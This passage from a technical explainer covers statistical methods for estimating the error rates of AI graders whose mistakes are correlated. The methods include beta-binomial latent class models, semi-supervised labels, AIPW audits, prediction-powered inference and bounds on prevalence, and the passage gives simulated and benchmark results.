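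|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 18.0% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 18.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row is equivalent to a panel of three identical copies of B. The estimated sensitivity dips at a correlation of 0.5 because the model's failure class then includes many sound items that B flags often but not always.

### The beta-binomial model

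Zhang and Martinez's alternative gives each item its own probability that the grader will flag it. Within each true class, these probabilities follow a beta distribution,

beta(μs, (1 − μ)s), with s = (1 − ρ) / ρ.

The mean μ is Se for failures and 1 − Sp for sound items. The number of flags then has a beta-binomial distribution. At ρ = 0, every item in a class has the same probability of being flagged, which gives the binomial model. As ρ approaches 1, these probabilities move toward 0 and 1, so the grader flags a given item either almost always or almost never.

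The same ρ applies to both classes, which makes four unknowns. At least four verdicts per item are therefore necessary, but four are not always enough. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two very different graders would produce identical frequencies of zero, one, two, three and four acceptances:

| Quantity | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 25% |
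| Wrong answers accepted | 15% | 38% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict distinguishes these two solutions. Zhang and Martinez prove that five verdicts are enough for almost every combination of values, provided that J is positive and ρ is below 1.

Engineers had already used a similar model for factory inspection. Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2012), in *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates*, modelled a system that inspects the same part several times. They let the error rates vary by a different amount in each class, so the model has five unknowns and requires at least five inspections per part. In their simulations, assuming fixed error rates could seriously bias the estimates even though the correlations were below 0.1. Allowing the rates to vary when they were fixed reduced precision only slightly.

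Danila and colleagues considered it unreasonable for many parts to have an error rate close to 1, so they excluded distributions of that shape, which keeps the correlation below 0.5. The correlations that Zhang and Martinez found on the balanced split are all above 0.5, so items that a grader gets wrong nearly every time are common for these AI graders, even though Danila and colleagues could dismiss such cases for parts.

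### How well the correction works

The table shows how many of the 95 percent intervals contained the error rates calculated from the human labels. Each split has 21 combinations of grader and prompt.

| Model and error rate | Balanced split | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifyBench-Hard, only settings with J above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, wrong answers accepted | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 14 |
| Beta-binomial, wrong answers accepted | 19 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 12 of 14 |
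| Beta-binomial, correct answers rejected | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 14 |

The beta-binomial model is a great improvement, but its intervals can be too wide to be useful. Zhang and Martinez ran the model both with and without known labels in some settings. In those settings, the model without labels gave intervals for the share of correct answers that averaged 63 percentage points wide, and its estimates were off by an average of 11 points.

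Simulations show that some bias remains when the correlation is high. In the next table, the simulated grader gives ten verdicts per item. It accepts 15 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, so its error rates add up to 0.25. Coverage is the share of simulations whose 95 percent interval contained 0.25.

| Correlation | Binomial, average estimate | Binomial, coverage | Beta-binomial, average estimate | Beta-binomial, coverage |
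|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 96% | 0.25 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 59% | 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 1% | 0.23 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.15 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 36% |

At a correlation of 0.90, even the beta-binomial model estimates only a quarter of the true total, and increasing the number of verdicts from 10 to 20 barely changes this. At that correlation, almost every item is flagged on every run or on none. Such data could come from a grader that rarely makes mistakes or from one that makes many and repeats them. If every run agrees, the data contain only the share of items flagged, and no number of repeats can determine the error rates.

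These coverage figures are worse than those for the real verdicts on the balanced split, where the correlations were similar. The simulations used a different kind of interval, an approximation based on the curvature of the likelihood, and Zhang and Martinez note that the two kinds need not agree.

### Why recovery depends on J

The model separates failures from sound items by how often the grader flags them. If the number of verdicts per item, J, is small, a failure and a sound item are likely to get similar numbers of flags, and the model cannot reliably tell one wide distribution from a mixture of two.

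Zhang and Martinez simulated graders with three values of J. Each grader judged 500 answers ten times each, and 30 percent of the answers were correct. The repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.5. The typical error is the root mean squared error in the estimated share of correct answers.

| Quantity | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 15% | 45% | 70% |
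| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Typical error, beta-binomial | 8 points | 32 points | 38 points |
| Typical error, majority vote | 7 points | 22 points | 32 points |
| Coverage, beta-binomial | 67% | 33% | 32% |
| Coverage, majority vote | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, both methods | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The beta-binomial model ranked items no better than majority vote and estimated the share of correct answers less accurately at all three values of J. But its estimates reflected more of the uncertainty, though far from all of it.

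When J is negative, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The model assumes the opposite, so it tends toward the mirror-image solution, which ranks the items in reverse. This also happened with real verdicts on VerifyBench-Hard. Without a reference answer, all seven graders had a J between −0.32 and −0.10, and the beta-binomial intervals never contained either error rate.

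The remaining four misses in the coverage table all involved gemma-3-1b-it, the smallest model. Its J was between 0.07 and 0.16 in those settings, and its correlation was between 0.78 and 0.96. Zhang and Martinez advise that individual items are classified much less accurately when J is below about 0.5, and unreliably when it is below about 0.2. An evaluator needs some known labels to find out whether J is high enough.

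### Consistent but wrong

Suppose a response gives the wrong date for a treaty, and the AI grader learned the same wrong date in training. The grader may pass the response ten times out of ten. Repeated grading reveals the grader's usual verdict on the item, which in this case is wrong. A person who looks up the date could catch the mistake because their verdict doesn't depend on what the grader learned.

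Under the beta-binomial model, a unanimous verdict can be weaker evidence than it would be if the verdicts were independent. If B flags an item once, the probability that it is a failure is 0.50. With a correlation of 0.8, B flags 5.5 percent of sound items all ten times, and ten flags out of ten raise the probability of failure only to 0.63. If B's verdicts were independent, the probability that the item was sound after ten flags would be less than 1 in 300 million.

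The model still cannot identify which unanimous verdicts are wrong. If J is positive, more flags mean a higher probability of failure in both the binomial and beta-binomial models, so both rank the items in the same order as a count of flags would.

Comparisons of graders also show that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) asked two small models to rate each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but agreed less with human ratings. The difference in agreement with humans was largest in mathematics, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen.

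In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that AI graders can give consistent verdicts that depend partly on the order of the responses. They asked graders to choose the better of two responses and showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position in 69 percent of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62.5 percent, although both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95. Repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed this bias, because the graders would mostly have given the same verdict again. Frontier models were generally less biased in this way.

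Asking the grader which items are difficult doesn't solve the problem either. In Zhang and Martinez's data, difficulty ratings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.31 with how often the grader was wrong. Accounting for these ratings removed at most 35 percent of the excess variation between items, and less than 15 percent for four of the six models Zhang and Martinez could compare. The graders rated nearly every item as easy, and one placed all 250 in the lowest two of five difficulty levels.

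## Known labels, bounds and sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who cannot justify the independence assumption needs information beyond the graders' verdicts, and known labels are the best source. The evaluator can add them to a latent class model, or use them to estimate the prevalence without modeling the graders' errors. If there are too few labels for either, the evaluator can assume a limit on the graders' error rates or on their shared mistakes, and report every prevalence consistent with that limit.

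### Known labels in a latent class model

If nobody has labelled an item, its pattern of verdicts v contributes a sum over both classes to the likelihood:

θP(v | failure) + (1 − θ)P(v | sound).

A known failure contributes only the first term, and a known sound item contributes only the second. In the EM algorithm, each known item's posterior stays at 1 or 0 in every round. Statisticians call a model fitted to both labelled and unlabelled items semi-supervised.

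Known labels determine which class is which. The mirror-image solution gives a good grader a low sensitivity, so under that solution the grader's flags on known failures would be very improbable. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez prove that with some known labels, the beta-binomial model needs only two verdicts per item instead of five and allows J to be negative. The proof assumes that the evaluator chooses which items to label without regard to their true status.

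Labels also make it possible to drop the independence assumption. Without it, a model of three graders has eight more unknowns than frequencies. Labels provide the missing information, which is the share of failures within each of the eight patterns of verdicts.

They can also show which graders share mistakes. In the earlier example with two humans and two AI graders, a model in which the AI graders share mistakes and one in which the humans do fitted the verdicts equally well. But the models imply different failure rates for the items that both AI graders flag and both humans pass, which make up 3.1 percent of the total. The rate is 9 percent under the correct model and 98 percent under the false one. An expert who labelled ten of these items would probably find no more than two failures, which would rule out the false model. This helps explain Albert and Dodd's 2008 finding that the assumed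 dependence structure matters little when a small share of the labels is known.

Known labels do not fully correct the bias in a model that still assumes independence, because the model must also fit the unlabelled items. Much of the bias can remain if these greatly outnumber the labelled items.

### What a few labels improved

Zhang and Martinez tested how much labels help on their benchmark of repeated verdicts. They chose nine combinations of grader, prompt and data set, three with J near each of 0.16, 0.62 and 0.91, and gave the beta-binomial model the true status of 5 to 50 percent of the items. The table shows the average error in the estimated prevalence and the AUC for ranking the unlabelled items.

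| Measure | No labels | 5% labelled | 10% labelled | 20% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, J ≈ 0.16 | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Error, J ≈ 0.62 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Error, J ≈ 0.91 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| AUC, J ≈ 0.16 | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.648 |
| AUC, J ≈ 0.62 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.807 | 0.791 |
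| AUC, J ≈ 0.91 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.960 |

Labelling 5 percent of the items, or five to seven items, removed most of the error in the prevalence estimate for the weakest graders. It made little difference for the better graders, where the error was already small.

The labels did not improve verdicts on individual items. For example, a grader with a J of 0.16 might flag 58 percent of failures and 42 percent of sound items. A flag from this grader multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.4, and knowing the two rates more precisely does not make the flag more informative. At J near 0.16, ranking was worse with a few labels than with none. The labelled version of the model allows J to be negative, and it ranked the items in reverse in six of the 15 runs with 5 percent labelled.

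Zhang and Martinez's sampling method makes the improvement in the prevalence estimate look larger than it would be in practice. They drew the labelled items separately from the correct and incorrect answers, in proportion to their numbers, which kept the share of failures among the labelled items close to the true share. An evaluator who does not yet know which answers are correct cannot do this. If half of the items are failures, the share of failures in a random sample of seven will differ from one half by 16 percentage points on average. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that their results overstate the value of small labelled samples.

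They also tried giving the labelled items extra weight in the likelihood. This narrowed the intervals by a factor of up to 1.7 without making the estimates more accurate, so they advise against it.

### Auditing a random sample

An evaluator who only needs the prevalence can label a random sample and report the share of failures in it. The AI graders' verdicts can then make this estimate more precise without affecting its validity. Ameur and colleagues recommend this approach whenever there is a budget for human labels, and recommend using the latent class model as a sensitivity analysis.

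Their estimator is called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). Let Dᵢ be 1 if item i is a failure and 0 if it is sound. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the evaluator audits the item, and φᵢ the probability of auditing it, which the evaluator sets in advance. Finally, let mᵢ be a prediction of Dᵢ from the graders' verdicts. The estimated prevalence is the average over all n items of

mᵢ + (Rᵢ / φᵢ)(Dᵢ − mᵢ).

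An unaudited item contributes only its prediction, while an audited one also contributes the error in its prediction, scaled up to represent similar items that nobody audited. Suppose a failure, whose true value is 1, has a prediction of 0.02 and a 10 percent chance of being audited. It contributes 0.02 when unaudited and 0.02 + 10 × 0.98 = 9.82 when audited, so its average contribution is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 9.82 = 1, which equals the true value.

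Any other prediction would also have given an average of 1, because the prediction cancels out. The estimator is therefore unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong, provided that no item's prediction uses that item's audit label. A common way to ensure this is to divide the items into groups and predict each group with a model fitted to the others.

Poor predictions make the estimate less precise. Suppose that graders A, B and C examine 10,000 items with a true prevalence of 10 percent, that B and C again share both kinds of mistake, and that the evaluator audits a random 10 percent of the items.

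| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Audit labels alone | 10% | 0.95 points |
| AIPW, predictions from the model that wrongly assumes independence | 10% | 0.72 points |
| AIPW, correct predictions | 10% | 0.56 points |

Without an audit, the model that wrongly assumes independence would estimate a prevalence of 13.4 percent. Using its predictions in AIPW is still better than using none. With correct predictions, the audit gives an estimate as precise as about 2,800 labels would give alone.

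Ameur and colleagues compared AIPW with the formulas in a simulation with three graders and human labels that were always right. The formulas, which use no labels, had an average error of 0.0085 when the graders erred independently and 0.0343 when their errors were most dependent. With a 10 percent audit, AIPW's average error stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096. The formulas were about as accurate as AIPW only when the graders' errors were independent or nearly so.

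The audit can also concentrate on doubtful items. For a fixed number of labels, the best φ is proportional to √[m(1 − m)], which is largest when the probability of failure is one half. In the example, the evaluator would audit 44 percent of the items that B and C flag and A passes, but only 4 percent of those that nobody flags. The standard error would fall from 0.56 to 0.42 points. Because the evaluator does not know the correct predictions in advance, Ameur and colleagues estimate them from a pilot audit. They also set a minimum audit probability for every item. The minimum matters if all the graders miss the same kind of failure, because those failures are among the items that nobody flags.

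Ordinary 95 percent intervals do not account for an evaluator checking the results during an audit and stopping once the interval looks narrow enough. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated the interval after every item, up to 3,000 items, and it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of audits. They propose a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks. It contained the true value at every check in 99.5 percent of audits.

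### How auditing compares with a semi-supervised model

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method that audits all items with equal probability. In its simplest form, it uses the AI grader's verdict as the prediction. Zhang and Martinez compared it with their semi-supervised model in the earlier simulation of graders with three values of J. They revealed the true status of 50 of the 500 answers, and choosing these at random avoids the flaw in their benchmark experiment. The table gives the root mean squared error in the estimated prevalence, in percentage points.

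| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class model without labels | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Latent class model with labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The 50 labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

The latent class model has an advantage here because the simulated data follow its assumptions exactly. Prediction-powered inference does not need those assumptions, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 94 to 95 percent of simulations for all three graders.

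With a weak grader, ten verdicts on each of 500 answers added almost nothing to the 50 labels. Prediction-powered inference was less accurate than the labels alone because it used the majority verdict as the prediction, which is mostly noise for a weak grader. Fitting the predictions to the audit labels avoids most of this loss. If the verdicts are uninformative, the fitted predictions are nearly the same for every item, and the estimate is close to the share of failures in the audit.

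### Using labels from another data set

Evaluators often have known labels from an earlier calibration set instead of a random audit of the current batch. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues use such labels to estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the current flag rate. Their confidence interval allows for sampling error in both data sets. In terms of failures, the variance of the estimate is approximately

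[p(1 − p)/n + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²,

where p is the flag rate on n new items, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known failures and known sound items.

This method works even if failures are much more common in the calibration set than in the current batch. Suppose half of the calibration items are failures, compared with 10 percent of the current ones, and grader B has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both sets. B flags 18 percent of the current items, and the correction recovers the true rate of 10 percent. Prediction-powered inference would instead add B's average error in the calibration set. That average is zero, because B's misses and false alarms cancel when half of the items are failures, so the estimate would stay at 18 percent.

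The drawback is lower precision when the labels do come from the current batch. With 1,000 random labels and unlimited verdicts from B, the correction has a standard error of 1.19 points, compared with 0.95 for the labels alone and 0.74 for AIPW. The correction uses the labels only to estimate B's error rates, not to estimate the prevalence directly. When half of the items are failures and B's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than the same number of labels used alone. At a prevalence of 10 percent, both must be above about 0.93.

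Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. An AI grader may still be worthwhile on a task like Chatbot Arena if the labels already exist and new ones would be expensive.

The correction also requires the grader's error rates to be the same in the calibration data and the data being corrected. Ameur and colleagues simulated four AI agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the grader's accuracy. Even when the correction used the grader's exact average error rates from the calibration data, the corrected success rates were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and ranked the four agents incorrectly in all 250 attempts. A random audit of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 percentage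 points.

### When the audit labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. If the auditors share the AI graders' blind spot, the estimate is unbiased for the wrong quantity. In the earlier example, 10 percent of items were failures, and 4 percent of all items were failures that looked acceptable to every grader. If auditors missed these but made no other mistakes, they would find failures in 6 percent of items. With 1,000 audits, the 95 percent interval would run from about 4.5 to 7.5 percent, and a larger audit would only narrow it around 6 percent. Agreement between auditors and graders would also be misleadingly high.

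Auditors' mistakes matter even when the graders do not share them. An auditor as accurate as the invented human A would report failures in 12.5 percent of items instead of the true 10 percent. Randomization ensures that the sample represents the batch, but it does not correct errors in the labels.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving auditors evidence that the graders did not have. An auditor can run code instead of reading it, or check a claim against its original source. Auditors should also decide before seeing the AI verdicts, so that they cannot copy those verdicts. If the labels are still in doubt, the evaluator can treat them as verdicts from another imperfect grader, which Zhang and Martinez suggest as future work. The model then needs assumptions again about which errors are independent.

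### Bounds from minimum accuracy

Without labels for the current batch, an evaluator can report a range instead of a single estimate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer calculate such ranges in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* without restricting how the graders' errors are related. They show that verdicts alone are then consistent with any prevalence of failures from 0 to 100 percent, because the graders might respond to failures and sound items in the same way. Assuming that failures get at least as many flags as sound items does not narrow the range, because both could still get the same number.

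A minimum accuracy does narrow it. Suppose outside evidence shows that a grader's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. The grader must flag at least a share a of the failures, so its flag rate p is at least aθ. It can flag at most all of the failures and a share 1 − b of the sound items. Together, these limits give

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a.

With several graders, the prevalence must lie within every grader's range. If the minimums for A, B and C equal their true error rates, A gives the upper limit and B the lower, so the combined range is 8.9 to 15.6 percent. An evaluator who knew the exact rates could calculate the prevalence from any one grader. If every minimum is 5 points lower, the range widens to 3.5 to 16.7 percent. The lower limit moves more because it depends on specificity and failures are rare.

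Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 AI responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had classified as toxic or not. Expert review found 65 percent of them toxic.

| Information used | Range for the share of toxic responses |
|---|---|
| Number of flags per response, average accuracy of the three graders | 34.8–73.1% |
| Each grader's flag rate and accuracy | 49.7–70.7% |
| Each grader's flag rate and the lower confidence limits of its accuracy | 46.8–74.4% |

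Recording which grader gave each flag nearly halved the width of the range. But both limits came from GPT-4, the most accurate grader, and adding the full pattern of agreement among the three graders did not narrow the range further. If nothing is known about how the graders' errors are related, a panel may be no more informative than its most accurate grader.

The accuracy figures came from expert labels on the same 1,000 responses, and those labels alone are enough to estimate the share of toxic responses to within about 3 percentage points. The bounds are more useful when the accuracy figures come from an earlier data set and it is reasonable to expect the minimums to hold for the new one.

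When some kinds of item have no labels, a range can also show the resulting uncertainty. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a grader's accuracy was known for 80 percent of an AI agent's runs. Successes among those runs made up 44.5 percent of all runs. The remaining 20 percent could have been anything from all failures to all successes, so the overall success rate was between 44.5 and 64.5 percent. The true rate was 52.5 percent. Applying the grader's accuracy on short runs to all runs gave an estimate of 43.1 percent, which is below this range.

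### Bounds on shared mistakes

An evaluator can also assume that mistakes are shared only up to a limit. For three graders, Ameur and colleagues start from the three covariances and the third moment, which would determine the prevalence if errors were independent. They let each of these four numbers differ from its value under independence by at most a chosen limit Γ. The dependence-envelope set contains every prevalence for which some possible set of error rates keeps all four differences within Γ.

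In their simulated example, the true success rate was 0.525, and the formulas that assume independence gave 0.502. When Γ equaled the actual amount of dependence in the simulation, the set ran from 0.413 to 0.597. With Γ at half that amount, the set ran from 0.457 to 0.547 and still contained the true value.

In other cases, a limit that is too low can produce a set that excludes the true prevalence. Suppose an evaluator of the invented graders knows that A errs independently of B and C, and sets the limit at the true dependence between B and C. The set then runs from 8.7 to 15.3 percent and contains the true prevalence of 10 percent. If the evaluator allows only half as much dependence, the set runs from 11.1 to 15.1 percent and misses the true prevalence.

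The verdicts do not show how large Γ should be. Ameur and colleagues suggest three sources for the limit:

- Human labels from a separate calibration set can show how often the graders err together.
- Changing items in controlled ways can show how the graders respond. For example, an evaluator could make replies longer without changing whether they are failures, and see whether all the graders become more lenient.
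- The evaluator can commit to a plausible range before seeing the results, which prevents choosing a limit that gives a convenient answer.

The labels in the toxicity data show that the three AI graders erred together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. All three missed the same 14.2 percent of the toxic responses, compared with 4.5 percent expected under independence. They all flagged the same 4.3 percent of the non-toxic responses, compared with an expected 0.3 percent. A limit based on such figures depends on accurate labels, and it would be too low if the auditors shared the graders' mistakes. It also may not hold for the new batch, which may contain different kinds of difficult item.

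If none of these sources is available, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting the estimate under independence together with a sensitivity curve, which shows how the estimate changes as the assumed dependence increases. For the invented graders, three points on the curve are:

| Assumed dependence between B and C | Estimated prevalence | Estimated sensitivity of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 0.57 |
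| Half the true amount | 11.8% | 0.66 |
| The true amount | 10.0% | 0.80 |

The curve shows that the human's apparent weakness depends on the assumption that the AI graders err independently, but it does not show which row is right. A Bayesian analysis could replace the curve with a prior on the amount of dependence, but the result would depend on that prior.

### Checking for contradictions

Sometimes the verdicts alone can prove that a panel is less accurate than the evaluator requires. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a test that goes through every possible number of items in each true class and checks whether all the graders could meet the required accuracy. If they could not under any of these possibilities, at least one grader must fall short. The test needs no known labels and no assumption about how the graders' errors are related.

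Suppose two graders examine the same 100 replies, and each is assumed to have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.80. The first flags 10 replies, so there can be at most 12 failures, or that grader would have missed more than a fifth of them. The second flags 60, so there must be at least 50 failures, or that grader would have wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the other replies. No number of failures satisfies both limits. Chen and colleagues use the same limits for the prevalence, and they also interpret an empty range as evidence that the assumed accuracy is wrong.

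Comparing verdicts item by item can reveal contradictions that the totals do not. The invented graders' totals are consistent with every sensitivity and specificity being at least 0.90. If they all are, B's flag rate implies that at least 8.9 percent of items are failures. A and C would each miss at most a tenth of these failures, so both would flag at least 80 percent of them, or 7.1 percent of all items. But only 5.8 percent of items are flagged by both, so at least one of the three graders must be less accurate than assumed.

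The test does not identify which grader is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the problem may also lie in the task, if no answer key could be consistent with the required accuracy. The test also cannot detect a mistake that all the graders share.
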